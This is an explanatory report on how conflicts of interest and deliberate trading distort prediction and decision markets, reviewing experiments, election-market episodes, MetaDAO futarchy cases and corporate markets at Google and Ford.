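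*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports that senders' messages were more informative than in the most informative equilibrium, and that receivers relied on them more heavily. Even so, average payoffs were very close to the theoretical prediction. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar excess honesty among Taiwanese participants in a game with five states. Behaviour was closer to the theory in a simpler version with three states, which suggests that some of the honesty came from people not working out how best to lie.

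Some people also dislike lying. If a lie of size d causes the flood engineer discomfort of kd², that discomfort acts like a quadratic scoring rule. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses such advisers. In the simplest case, with no upper limit on reports, the engineer exaggerates by b/k. With b at 0.05 and k at 0.5, she reports 0.10 too much and the city subtracts 0.10, so it learns the exact amount. If the scale has a maximum, reports bunch together at the top and the city can't tell the highest amounts apart. A decision maker could therefore get good advice from someone who only mildly dislikes lying, but would need to know how strong that dislike was.

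### Analysts whose employers want business

Securities analysts give advice with much more money at stake. Their employers often earn fees from the companies the analysts rate, for example by helping them sell shares to the public. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, by Michaely and Womack, compares "buy" recommendations from analysts whose banks had recently taken a company public with those from unaffiliated analysts. Shares that the affiliated analysts recommended did worse before, during and after the recommendation. Michaely and Womack conclude that the market didn't recognise the full extent of the bias.

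Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, measure conflicts more broadly, including the hope of winning business from companies that aren't yet clients. They find that larger conflicts go with more favourable ratings, but that share prices and trading volumes respond as if investors discount conflicted advice. Both studies find bias, but they reach different conclusions about whether it misleads investors.

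A link between business ties and optimism doesn't prove that the ties cause the optimism, since a company may prefer a bank whose analyst already likes its shares. A 2003 legal settlement provides a better test. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* explains that the settlement followed charges that conflicts within investment banks had led to fraudulent or misleading research. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (2017), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that affiliated analysts' excess optimism then fell substantially at the 12 banks that the settlement penalised. It persisted at large banks outside the settlement, where new industry-wide rules did little to curb it. The researchers attribute the difference to the higher expected cost of publishing biased research at the penalised banks.

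## Do informed traders defeat manipulators?

Readers who spot a biased analyst can discount her advice. In a prediction market, traders who spot a bias can also make money from it. Suppose a company's market gives its software project a 56% chance of shipping on time, and the board will cancel the project if the price falls below 50 cents. A manager who wants it cancelled sells contracts until the price is 45 cents. Anyone who still believes the chance is 56% can buy at that price and expect to make 11 cents per contract, so the manager is in effect paying other traders to push the price back up. Whether they succeed depends on what they know, how much money they have and how soon the board decides.

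### Why a manipulator might improve the price

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* that a market can become more accurate when someone wants to distort it. They adapt Albert Kyle's model of an informed trader who hides among *noise traders*, people who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to an asset's value. Dealers see only the total of all orders and set the price at their best estimate of the value.

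Suppose the value has a standard deviation of $10 and the noise traders' combined order has a standard deviation of 100 units. In the simplest version of Kyle's model, a trader who knows the value expects to earn half the product of those two numbers, or $500. Her trading halves the dealers' uncertainty about the value, measured as variance. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, she can trade twice as heavily without revealing more of what she knows, so the price is exactly as accurate as before but she expects to earn $1,000. If learning the value costs $700, a trader will therefore pay to learn it only in the noisier market.

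Hanson and Oprea model a manipulator who wants the price near a target and whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap. The other traders don't know her target, but they know its average and allow for it, so the average has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of her trading works like noise, which makes research more profitable. Greater uncertainty about her target can therefore make the price more accurate.

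In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies to a worry that coal and oil companies would distort a market on climate change. He says manipulators improve accuracy only on average, across everything the manipulator might have wanted and everything anyone might have known. He accepts that a particular purchase still raises the price if other traders think the buyer may know something. A reader asked how the market could ignore a manipulator without also ignoring an insider with real news. It can't, because their orders look the same, so the price moves part of the way for both.

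This is less reassuring for a board with only one decision to make, because the price still falls on the day the manager sells, even if the possibility of manipulation attracted better-informed traders months earlier.

Hanson and Oprea's model assumes that traders can choose how much to spend on information, are indifferent to risk, pay no trading costs and never run out of money. It also assumes that there is only one manipulator, and that everyone knows how strongly she wants to move the price but not what price she wants. A reader who quoted these assumptions on Overcoming Bias thought that unlimited budgets and a known strength of desire made the model useless for real policy questions. Hanson answered that a model needn't be realistic to be persuasive, although he and Oprea accept in the paper that people can reasonably question its empirical relevance.

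Two other assumptions matter when a forecast triggers a decision. Hanson describes manipulators as noise traders because their trades are unrelated to the asset's true value, but someone hiding bad news wants a high price because the true value is low. The model also assumes that a manipulator's stake changes smoothly with the price, whereas a trigger makes it all-or-nothing.

### Attacks that failed

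Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in the laboratory in 2006, in an experiment that Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) describe in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half knew one amount it would not pay, and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to work out what it would pay. In some sessions, the experimenters gave certain traders a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders knew that these traders wanted a high price and allowed for it, so the manipulation didn't work.

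A follow-up by Oprea and colleagues added observers, who watched the market and guessed whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Manipulators earned a bonus based on how many observers guessed a target value unrelated to the true one. They tried to move the price, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate. However, each manipulator bore their own trading losses while all of them shared the benefit, so each had a reason to leave the manipulation to the others.

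Real election markets have also recovered from attacks. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) study the TradeSports exchange, where a single trader's sales on 15 October 2004 cut the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 within three minutes. About three minutes after the selling stopped, the effect was no longer statistically detectable. An attack in September had lowered the price by 13 points over 14 minutes, and its effect lasted about 45 minutes longer. Rhode and Strumpf hesitate to call the October attack a failure because it used about $20,000 and got into the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

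They find the same pattern in New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, when party agents bet openly and newspapers printed the odds. People bet $158 million, in 2000 dollars, on the 1916 presidential race, more than twice what the campaigns spent. After alleged manipulation attempts, prices returned close to their earlier levels within days.

Historical cases can't show what the price would have been without the attack. Rhode and Strumpf therefore ran an experiment on the Iowa exchange in 2000, using random trades that made up about 2% of the volume. The exchange had two markets linked to the same candidates' vote shares, so they could attack one and compare it with the other. Prices typically recovered within a few hours. But as Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) point out in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, the experiment consisted of only 15 bets, which makes a small lasting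 effect hard to detect.

### A manipulator with a third of the money

Deck and colleagues thought that earlier experiments had been too easy on the market, so they designed one to favour the manipulator. Eight traders each received a clue about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100, and each clue had a two-thirds chance of being right. Most rounds also included a manipulator, who knew the answer and had four times as much cash as any other trader, or a third of the total. A group of forecasters watched the market and divided 100 units between the two possible outcomes. The manipulator's pay depended only on how badly the forecasters did, not on trading profits.

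Without manipulators, average prices had a correlation of 0.69 with the best possible estimate from all eight clues, or 0.59 in a session where traders had more cash. With manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Forecasters with some experience of these markets did no better than guessing, and novices did worse because they tended to put more money on the wrong outcome (a correlation of −0.51 with the truth).

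The manipulators, who were the best-informed traders, made a trading profit in almost 70% of the rounds in which they were active, while the ordinary traders lost 9% of their starting cash on average. This is the reverse of Hanson and Oprea's mechanism, in which the manipulator's losses reward people for being informed.

Orders that nobody had yet accepted still contained some information. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and offers, so the balance between bids and offers still reflected what other people thought. The forecasters who earned most paid attention to it. A board would find the balance hard to use, though, because its meaning depended on whether a manipulator was present. Offers outnumbered bids by an average of about 1.9 when the asset was worthless in ordinary rounds, and by almost the same amount when it was valuable in manipulated rounds.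 A forecaster would first have to work out whether there was a manipulator, perhaps from the volume of trade, which averaged 26 transactions a round with one and 16 without. Deck and colleagues also wonder whether a more sophisticated manipulator would place misleading orders once people started watching them.

The experiment had only one session of each kind, so the same eight traders produced all of the manipulated prices. The result shows that a rich and determined manipulator can make a market's prices uninformative, but not how often this would happen with other traders.

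### Holding a price in place

A similar trader may have been active in the 2012 US presidential election. For *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) obtained records of every transaction in the main election market on Intrade, an Irish exchange. One account made more than a third of all bets on Mitt Romney to win, and lost about $6.9 million.

A trader on Intrade placed very large standing orders to buy Romney contracts and sell Barack Obama contracts. The price of Romney contracts could not fall until other traders had sold enough to fill those orders. On election day, Intrade's prices barely moved for several hours while those on Betfair, a rival exchange, moved sharply. The trader withdrew the orders just as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls, and Intrade's prices immediately moved to match Betfair's.

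Rothschild and Sethi can't identify the trader or prove a motive. The trader might have wanted to profit from stocks that usually rose with Romney's chances, but that link seems to have broken down in 2012. The trader might also have been sincere but overconfident, since 87% of traders on Intrade never switched sides. Rothschild and Sethi think it more likely that the trader wanted to protect Romney's fundraising, morale and turnout, which would also explain why the orders disappeared when the voting ended. They call the attempt "modestly successful" but still judge the market's forecasts accurate overall.

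### Small pushes that last

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger field experiment on Manifold, the play-money site. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they took 817 markets and randomly raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five points, or did nothing. This opened a gap of ten points between the average prices of the first two groups. They then measured how much of it remained:

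| Time after the trade | Remaining gap | Share that had faded |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Among markets that had not settled by day 60, the gap was 5.9 points and 41% had faded. Most of the correction came in the first week.

The push faded more in some markets than in others. After a week, 47% of it had faded in markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, compared with 23% in the others, though this difference is only weakly significant. The figure was 33% in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in the rest, and it reached 37% in the quarter of markets with the most traders. About half of the push faded in markets with more recent activity, compared with a fifth in those with less. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these features at random, so something else about the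 markets could explain the differences.

One explanation for the lasting effect is that traders learn from prices. Someone who sees a price rise from 50% to 55% may suspect that the buyer knew something and raise their own estimate. This can be reasonable, since on most days a five-point rise probably does come from someone with an opinion, but a decision maker who reads the manipulated price is still misled. In simulations with eleven cautious traders, about 40% of a manipulator's push to the price faded when the traders ignored the price in forming their beliefs, and none of it faded when they adopted the market price as their belief.

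These markets were very cheap to move. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any that would have cost more than 200 units of play money to move by five points, and 200 units then bought a $2 donation to charity. Few people will spend an evening on research to correct an error worth so little. A follow-up in 110 markets used a currency convertible into dollars and found a similar result. Its pushes averaged about $16 and moved prices by four points. The gap narrowed, apparently faster than in the main experiment, but remained six days later.

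Nobody has run the same test in markets worth millions. Hanson and Oprea's argument implies that a distortion would fade faster there, because correcting it would pay better. Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests the opposite, because cautious traders would have to risk much more money to push the price back, and a very expensive trade might look like better evidence.

### How much money it takes

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market with 100 ordinary traders and one very rich trader, called a whale. The whale has a fixed opinion about what the contract is worth, while the others learn about the outcome's true probability from imperfect information.

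They also derive a simple formula. In an approximation of the model, each trader's order is proportional to their capital and to the difference between their valuation and the price. Let the true chance be η, the whale's valuation W and the whale's share of all capital ρ. If the other traders are right on average, buying and selling balance at the price m where

(1 − ρ)(η − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0,

which gives m − η = ρ(W − η). The error in the price equals the whale's share of the capital times the error in the whale's valuation.

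Smart and colleagues report that a whale needs about 40% of the capital to cause a meaningful error. Their whale values the contract only ten points too high, so by the formula, 40% of the capital moves the price by four points. A manipulator can move the price further with the same capital by trading as if the outcome were certain. If the software project has a true chance of 56% and the manager trades as if it were zero, he needs only about 11% of the capital to lower the price to 50%. If the true chance were 80%, he would need 37.5%.

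In the simulations, the distortion was temporary, but it was larger and lasted longer when other traders learned slowly or copied the market price. Well-informed traders earned more when a whale was present, as Hanson and Oprea would expect. But the number of traders was fixed, so those profits couldn't attract anyone new. If outsiders can bring in enough money, both the whale's share and the error shrink towards zero.

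Smart and colleagues note that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges that limited each person's stake to a few thousand dollars. Newer exchanges allow far larger positions, and Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle individual trades of up to $100 million. The older evidence is therefore less reassuring about markets where one person can hold a large share of the capital.

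### When decision makers stop trusting the price

Manipulators can also do harm by making people ignore a good forecast. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan ran 14 sessions, each with eight traders and four managers who played 14 rounds. In every round, one of three possible states was true, and traders could trade a separate contract on each state. Half the traders knew that one of the false states was false, and the other half could rule out the second, so their combined information identified the true state.

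After seeing the trading prices, the managers voted on a policy. They earned 400 units if they chose the policy that fitted the true state and lost 400 if they chose one that didn't. They could also keep the status quo, which paid 100. A manager should therefore vote for a new policy only if she thinks it has more than a 62.5% chance of being right. In about half the rounds, two of the traders were manipulators, who would earn 1,000 units if the managers chose a policy that the two knew to be wrong. Everyone learned whether manipulators were present in half the sessions, and in the rest they knew only that there was an even chance of it.

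| Manipulators present? | Did everyone know? | True state had the highest price | Managers chose the right policy | Average value of a manager's vote |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No | Yes | 93% | 93% | 312 |
| No | No | 95% | 76% | 237 |
| Yes | Yes | 75% | 59% | Below 100 |
| Yes | No | 68% | 43% | Below 100 |

The second row shows how much managers lost by suspecting manipulation when there were no manipulators. The prices were as informative as ever, and a manager who always voted for the policy with the highest price would have earned 374 units on average. The managers' actual votes were worth only 237. About 13% of their votes were for the status quo, and 11% were for a policy with a lower price.

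When manipulators were present, the prices were worse but still useful. Following the highest price would have earned roughly 200 units if everyone knew about the manipulators and 140 if they didn't. The managers would have done better by ignoring the market and keeping the status quo every time. Caution can't explain their poor results, because a cautious manager would have voted for the status quo. When they knew manipulators were present, they cast 30% of their votes against the highest price. The manipulators got the policy they wanted in about a fifth of these rounds.

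The managers could have protected themselves by checking how far the highest price was above the second highest. When it was at least four times as high, the state with the highest price was the true one in 25 of 28 manipulated markets. A board could likewise act only when one price is far above the others, and otherwise keep its usual policy.

### Why the results differ

Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on traders being able to respond to manipulation by doing more research or bringing in more money. Traders could do neither in the laboratory markets that manipulators damaged, because nobody could buy another clue and no outsider could join. Rounds were also short, at three minutes in Deck and colleagues' experiment and two in Choo and colleagues'. But the manipulators who failed in earlier experiments had weaker motives and had to pay for their own losses. Each group of experiments is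 a fair test of its own conditions. A company's internal market, with a few dozen employees and small stakes, probably has more in common with Deck and colleagues' market than with New York's election betting.

Knowing which way a manipulator will push helps other traders a great deal. In the 2006 experiment, everyone knew that certain traders wanted a high price, and the others allowed for this. In Choo and colleagues' experiment, traders did slightly better when they knew that manipulators were present, but they couldn't tell which state the manipulators were promoting. Declaring interests therefore helps here too, but less so when both sides have interested parties and nobody knows which of them is trading.

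An outside estimate gives traders a reason to disbelieve a distorted price. Distorted prices on Manifold recovered faster when the same question also appeared on Metaculus, and anyone who doubted Intrade's prices in 2012 could check Betfair. Elections attract several markets and hundreds of polls, but a software project inside one company has neither. Its traders have to rely more on the market price itself, and the manipulation may already have skewed their own estimates.

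How long a distortion lasts before the decision matters as much as its size. The TradeSports attack in October 2004 would have set off almost any trigger based on the latest price, but it would have moved a 24-hour average by less than a fifth of a point. Averaging does little against a distortion that other traders accept. On Manifold, more than 70% of the five-point push would have remained in an average over the following week. Averaging also does little against someone willing to spend millions to hold a price for as long as the decision maker is watching.

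None of these studies combined traders who had a stake in the decision with a binding trigger. No decision depended on the election markets or on the markets that Rasooly and Rozzi manipulated. In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, forecasters made investments for real money, but the investments affected only their own pay and the manipulators'. In the urn experiment by Teschner and colleagues, prices determined which urn the computer chose, but the traders didn't care which. Choo and colleagues came closest, because the managers' vote affected everyone's pay, including the manipulators'.

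Even there, the managers were free to ignore the prices. A binding rule would have prevented the losses from mistrust, and with the same prices it would have chosen better policies than the managers did. But the rule might have changed the prices. The manipulators had to mislead people who were already suspicious, and they got the policy they wanted only about a fifth of the time. Under a binding rule, they would have needed only to make the wrong contract slightly more expensive than the right one, so they would have had more reason to spend the money needed to do it.

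## What has happened where markets really decide?

Since November 2023, some cryptocurrency organisations have let markets make binding decisions, often with traders who had a stake in the result. Most use software from MetaDAO, a *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO), which is an online organisation whose money moves according to rules written in software. A DAO's *tokens* trade much like a company's shares. In most DAOs, token holders vote or delegate their votes, and a few people usually dominate. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest delegate in the median DAO controlled about 42% of the delegated votes. MetaDAO replaces the vote with a decision market.

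### How MetaDAO decides

Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* describes the procedure. Each proposal opens two markets in the DAO's token, one for "pass" and one for "fail". Traders split each dollar into a pass dollar and a fail dollar, much as in Hanson's 1996 design. After three days, the software compares the average prices in the two markets and passes the proposal if the pass average is at least 3% above the fail average. Trades in the market for the outcome that did not occur are then void.

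The measure of success is the token price, which traders set themselves, and no official measures the outcome later. If a proposal passes, pass tokens become ordinary tokens, which are worth whatever the next buyer will pay.

Averaging protects against brief price manipulation, but it gives the first day, when few people trade, as much weight as the last. If someone held the pass price 9% above the fail price for one quiet day, and the prices were equal on the other two days, the average gap would reach 3%. The software therefore limits how fast the price used in the average can move, according to Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview*. Each DAO can set its own trading period, margin and minimum liquidity.

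The margin makes the system awkward for small decisions. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* argues that it suits only decisions big enough to move the token price. In February 2025, MetaDAO nevertheless used a market to hire Hanson as an adviser, for tokens that CoinDesk (2025) valued at $24,000. Those tokens were 0.1% of the supply, so the whole supply was worth about $24 million. If the usual 3% margin applied, traders valued his advice at about $720,000 or more, at least 30 times its cost. The publicity may have been worth that much to a young organisation, but the price gap could also have been noise.

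### Small markets and large sums

By early 2025, MetaDAO's system had handled 62 decisions in nine DAOs, according to Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy*. Trading since May 2024 totaled $2.26 million. Decisions drew an average of about 246 trades, and the average trade was $219, which works out to roughly $54,000 per decision. Trading on proposals grew from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*.

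DAOs have used the markets to hire people, set founders' pay, raise money, destroy unissued tokens and choose products. In October 2025, MetaDAO's market rejected a plan to sell two venture capital firms $6 million of tokens at 30–40% below the market price. The discount would have given the firms a paper gain of between $2.6 million and $4 million. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports about $878,800 of trading, which is at most about a third of that gain. In June 2026, holders of another token, ZKFG, approved a buyout after $647,450 of trading. The pass price closed at $0.1614 and the fail price at $0.1545, according to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes*.

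The trading volumes are low enough that one rich trader could easily account for most of them. But volume doesn't measure the cost of changing a decision, because a large attack would attract new sellers, while a small, unnoticed one might need very little money.

### Attempts to force a proposal through

In the best-documented manipulation attempt, early in 2024, Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of META, MetaDAO's token, below the market price. He put $250,000 into the markets to get his proposal approved, but failed. In Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, MetaDAO's pseudonymous founder Proph3t explains that Hawkins bid as if approval would double the token's value. Other traders sold to him at that price, expecting to buy back later for less.

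Because the proposal failed, Hawkins would have recovered whatever he paid in the pass market, although Solana Compass says he "spent" the $250,000. The people who stopped him by selling to him there earned nothing, since they would have collected their profit only if the proposal had passed. An attacker can therefore try again at little cost, but defenders have to trade against every attempt.

In February 2024, the investment firm Pantera Capital also tried to buy $50,000 of META well below the market price, but traders rejected the offer, according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government*. In CoinDesk's *The Goal Is Number Go Up* (2024), the head of another DAO says that fighting over one order book consumed a week of his life. Enthusiasts may spend that much time on a new experiment, but an organisation can't count on them to do so for every proposal.

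These failures are encouraging, but they don't show how often manipulation works, because if a proposer quietly supported the pass price and won, the result would look like an ordinary approval.

### The liquidation of Ranger Finance

Ranger Finance, a trading platform, raised $8 million by selling tokens through MetaDAO in January 2026. The tokens soon fell below their sale price of 80 cents. On 3 March, a group of holders proposed to liquidate the treasury, alleging that the team had misstated its 2025 revenue to attract investors. The proposal passed after three days of trading. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Liquidation Divides Opinions on Futarchic Markets* reports that $5.04 million then came out of the treasury and the token's trading pool for holders to share.

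Ranger announced in May that it was closing. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit* quotes Ranger's co-founder Barrett Williams as saying that "people went unpaid", meaning staff, contributors and suppliers. He said the liquidation had disrupted the company's budget, but he also blamed a delay in the fundraising and the hacking of Drift, a platform Ranger relied on.

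Supporters of the vote thought it showed that investors could get their money back from a team that had let them down. Critics thought impatient traders had killed a young company. Both could be right, because the market only estimated whether liquidation would raise the token's value. If a token trades for less than its share of the cash, holders gain from liquidation whether or not anyone lied about revenue. That makes the pass price unusually easy to estimate and hard to distort. But unpaid wages don't lower the token price, so traders had no reason to take them into account.

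### Optimism's trial with play money

Optimism, a group of linked blockchain networks, tested futarchy in 2025 by letting forecasters award five grants of 100,000 OP, its own token. Its usual Grants Council separately chose five projects from the same list of 22. The aim was to pick the projects that would most increase deposits to Optimism's networks over 84 days.

The grants were real, but forecasters bet with play tokens, and Optimism promised OP rewards to the most successful. A project's supporters could therefore try to win it a grant without risking their own money, and Optimism suspects that some forecasters traded to influence the awards. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 430 participants, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

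The market and the council each picked five projects, two of which were the same. Total deposits grew by about $32.5 million more in the market's five than in the council's. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market's picks included the two best performers across both lists, but also the worst.

Its forecasts were far too high. Traders predicted growth of about $239 million for the five winners, while a participant in the discussion put the actual figure at about $31 million, an average overestimate of roughly $42 million per project. The fifth and sixth projects both had forecasts of $41.2 million after rounding, so a difference much smaller than the typical error decided who got the last grant. Overestimating every project by the same amount would not have changed the ranking, but the errors varied.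 Rocket Pool had the highest forecast, $59 million, and its deposits did not grow.

The council's side replied that the council had received little more than a list of names, not the detailed plans it normally examines, and suggested that a random selection would be a fairer comparison. Optimism answered that the council had been free to run its usual application process. In any case, choosing projects that will grow is different from choosing projects that a grant will help, and Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* treats the grants' effect as a separate question.

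Forecasters betting real money would at least risk losing it if they exaggerated. Uniswap Foundation's *Futarchy Meets Governance* announced a parallel pilot in which forecasters would deposit digital dollars, and the foundation's *Conditional Funding Markets* put two grants of $450,000 at stake.

### Supporting the pass price

A proposer might profit from manipulation even when the bets are real. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, uses hypothetical figures to work through several attacks.

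Suppose a consultant asks a DAO for $1 million for work it doesn't need. The fail price is $1.00, and the payment would reduce the token's fair value to $0.98. The DAO requires a 2% margin, so the consultant offers to buy every pass token that anyone will sell at $1.02. If the proposal passes, she loses 4 cents on each token she has bought. If traders sell her 10 million tokens, she loses $400,000 and still comes out $600,000 ahead. The attack stops paying only when they sell her

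$1,000,000 ÷ $0.04 = 25 million tokens.

If the proposal fails, her purchases are void and she loses only the cost of submitting it.

That is a great deal of selling. If the payment is the only harm, a 2% fall in value means that the whole DAO is worth $50 million, so holders of half its tokens would have to sell. In general, if the payment is a fraction t of the DAO's value and the margin is h, the share of tokens that people must sell to make the attack unprofitable is

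t ÷ (t + h).

Raising the margin to 5% would reduce that share from half to two sevenths, but the DAO would then reject good proposals that add less than 5% to its value.

Holders may not sell even if they dislike the proposal. Selling a pass token means giving up the investment for cash if the proposal passes. Someone who expects the token to reach $2 eventually won't sell at $1.02 to avoid a 2-cent loss. The DAO could let outsiders sell short, but they would worry that the proposer knew something they didn't. In another of the post's examples, a proposer asks for $750,000 and keeps the details secret. A sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that the deal is bad. If she sells a million pass tokens, she would earn $26,000 if the deal is bad and lose $60,000 if it is good. On average she would lose $8,400, so she stays out.

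The consultant's main difficulty is finding the money. She needs $10.2 million to buy 10 million tokens, even if she can later resell them at 98 cents each. She would need far less if traders sold as little as they usually have in MetaDAO's markets. If all $878,800 traded in October 2025 had been sales to someone in her position, she would have lost only about $34,000.

### Working only if opposed, and threatening harm

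A proposer can also use real work as a fallback. Suppose she asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that would cost her $180,000 to deliver, and the proposal doesn't strictly oblige her to deliver it. If she does nothing, the pass token is worth $0.99, so she loses 3 cents on each token she buys to support the price at $1.02. If traders sell her 4 million tokens, she loses $120,000, skips the work and keeps the remaining $180,000. If they sell her 10 million, doing nothing would lose her the full $300,000, so she does the work. The tokens are then worth what she paid, and she keeps $120,000 after the cost of the work.

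Her cost cannot exceed $180,000, and the DAO gets the work only if traders sell more than 6 million tokens. But traders who sell enough to make her deliver earn nothing, because the price they sold at turns out to be fair. A contract that required delivery would remove the loophole, provided the DAO could enforce it.

A threat may not require any trading. Suppose a firm that supplies a DAO's trading liquidity asks for a $500,000 renewal worth only $100,000. Paying would lower the token's fair value to $0.99. The firm says that it will withdraw if the DAO refuses, which reduces the fail price to $0.965. With a 2% margin, the pass price now has to reach only

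$0.965 × 1.02 = $0.9843,

so the proposal passes at its fair price of $0.99. The prices are correct, since paying really is better than suffering the withdrawal. The DAO would be better off if everyone knew in advance that it would never pay, but it can't make that commitment while it always follows the higher price.

### Does futarchy need a gatekeeper?

The post concludes that futarchy can't yet be both open to everyone and safe from these attacks, because someone has to reject vague proposals, optional promises and threats before trading starts. It acknowledges that these reviewers could admit harmful proposals of their own and block attempts to undo them. Review combined with random decisions is still the only defence its author knows of that covers every attack. The random decisions deal with proposals that exploit unresolved information.

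One reader thought the danger was mostly theoretical, because holders who see a DAO approve a payment worth 2% of its value will expect more such payments and mark the token down by much more than 2%. He recalled a developer who asked a DAO to hire him at an inflated salary, which might have cost it 1–2% of its value. The reader would have sold his tokens at a 5–10% discount if the proposal had passed. In the $1 million example, that discount would raise the consultant's loss to between 7 and 12 cents a token, so defeating her would take 8 to 14 million tokens instead of 25 million. The threat is even more fragile, because the pass price would have to fall by only another 0.6 cents.

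The post's author replied that each new proposal faces the same test, so one bad approval needn't make the next more likely. This is not very convincing, because the approval shows that too few people were willing to sell, and they will probably be just as reluctant next time. The author's other answers are stronger. Committed holders may refuse to sell even at a larger discount, and a firm that can do enough damage can still make paying look better than refusing. The reader's argument shows that attacks would be more expensive, but there is still a case for review.

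*Votes as buy orders*, another post on the forum, proposes a defence that doesn't need reviewers. Supporters of a decision would have to lock up money to buy out holders who voted against it. This would help holders who were unwilling to sell at the market price, but it wouldn't stop a threat that made refusal worse for everyone. A reader objected that the locked offers amount to free options, which someone could exploit by calling repeated votes.

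MetaDAO already has gatekeepers. Its disclosures, as Blockworks presents them, show that a group of key holders directed by its software contractor can cancel or remove proposals and change the code. MetaDAO also has discretion over fundraising, and SolanaFloor reported that it extended P2P.me's token sale and offered refunds when the project's team admitted betting on the result in March 2026. MetaDAO plans eventually to give up its powers over the code and proposals. Because its operators have been able to step in so far, its record is only limited evidence of how its markets would fare without that protection.

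## How do employees' interests distort a company's own prediction markets?

Employees who trade in their company's prediction market may have a job, a bonus or a good relationship with their manager at stake. The engineers who know best whether a software project will ship in December will also need other work if a low price leads the board to cancel it. If the company bars them from trading, their bias no longer affects the price, but the market also loses their knowledge.

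In the company markets that researchers have studied most closely, managers sometimes acted on prices, but no price automatically approved or cancelled anything. These markets therefore show how employees trade when a price might influence a decision, but they don't show how employees would trade if the price alone determined it.

### Google, Ford and a third company

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and a basic-materials company called Firm X in the 2015 published version. Cowgill had helped set up Google's markets while he worked there.

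| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–07 | 2010 | 2008–13 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff with relevant expertise | 58 invited employees |
| Number who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Main subjects | Quarterly company goals | Weekly car sales; appeal of new features | Economic data, commodity prices, politics |
| Rewards | Raffle worth $10,000 a quarter | A few $100 gift certificates | Recognition |
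| Squared error compared with the company's experts | 27% lower | 26% lower (sales only) | 8–9% lower |

Google's raffle was worth about $25 to $100 a quarter to each active trader, so nobody had much financial reason to be honest. The markets still did better than the experts at all three companies. Ford was the hardest test, because it employs specialists to forecast sales and plans production around their forecasts. But that comparison covers only 78 forecasts, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google, the "experts" were often product managers who had divided the possible results into ranges they thought equally likely, perhaps without much effort.

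Intel's results were less impressive. *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* reports that a betting system for forecasting sales was very accurate at short horizons, where it beat the official forecast 59% of the time.

### Optimism about one's own project

Researchers found that Google's employees overpaid by about 10 cents for contracts on the best outcome for the company, on a scale where a winning contract pays $1 and after allowing for other pricing errors. Most of the bias came from markets on whether projects would finish on time, where employees overpaid by 24 cents. Markets on product quality and on demand for Google's products showed no clear bias, and traders were too pessimistic about news from outside the company. Employees have more control over deadlines than over the other outcomes, so they may have been betting that projects would finish on time to impress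 their managers.

In Google's markets, people working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades. They bet optimistically more often than other traders, though the difference is statistically clear only for the friends. New employees were also unusually optimistic. Programmers tended to bet against the market's biases and earned more as a result. Opening the market to the whole company therefore brought in well-informed people with less reason to favor a particular project.

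Much of the optimism was probably sincere. After a 2% rise in Google's share price, traders paid 3–4 cents more for contracts on good outcomes the next day, and the effect disappeared a day later. Employees trying to mislead management would have had little reason to follow the stock market so closely. The overall bias also fell from about 21 cents at the start of the study to zero by the end, although employees presumably still wanted to look good in 2007. Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that inexperience, overconfidence and strategy all contributed, but they can't say how much of the bias was strategic.

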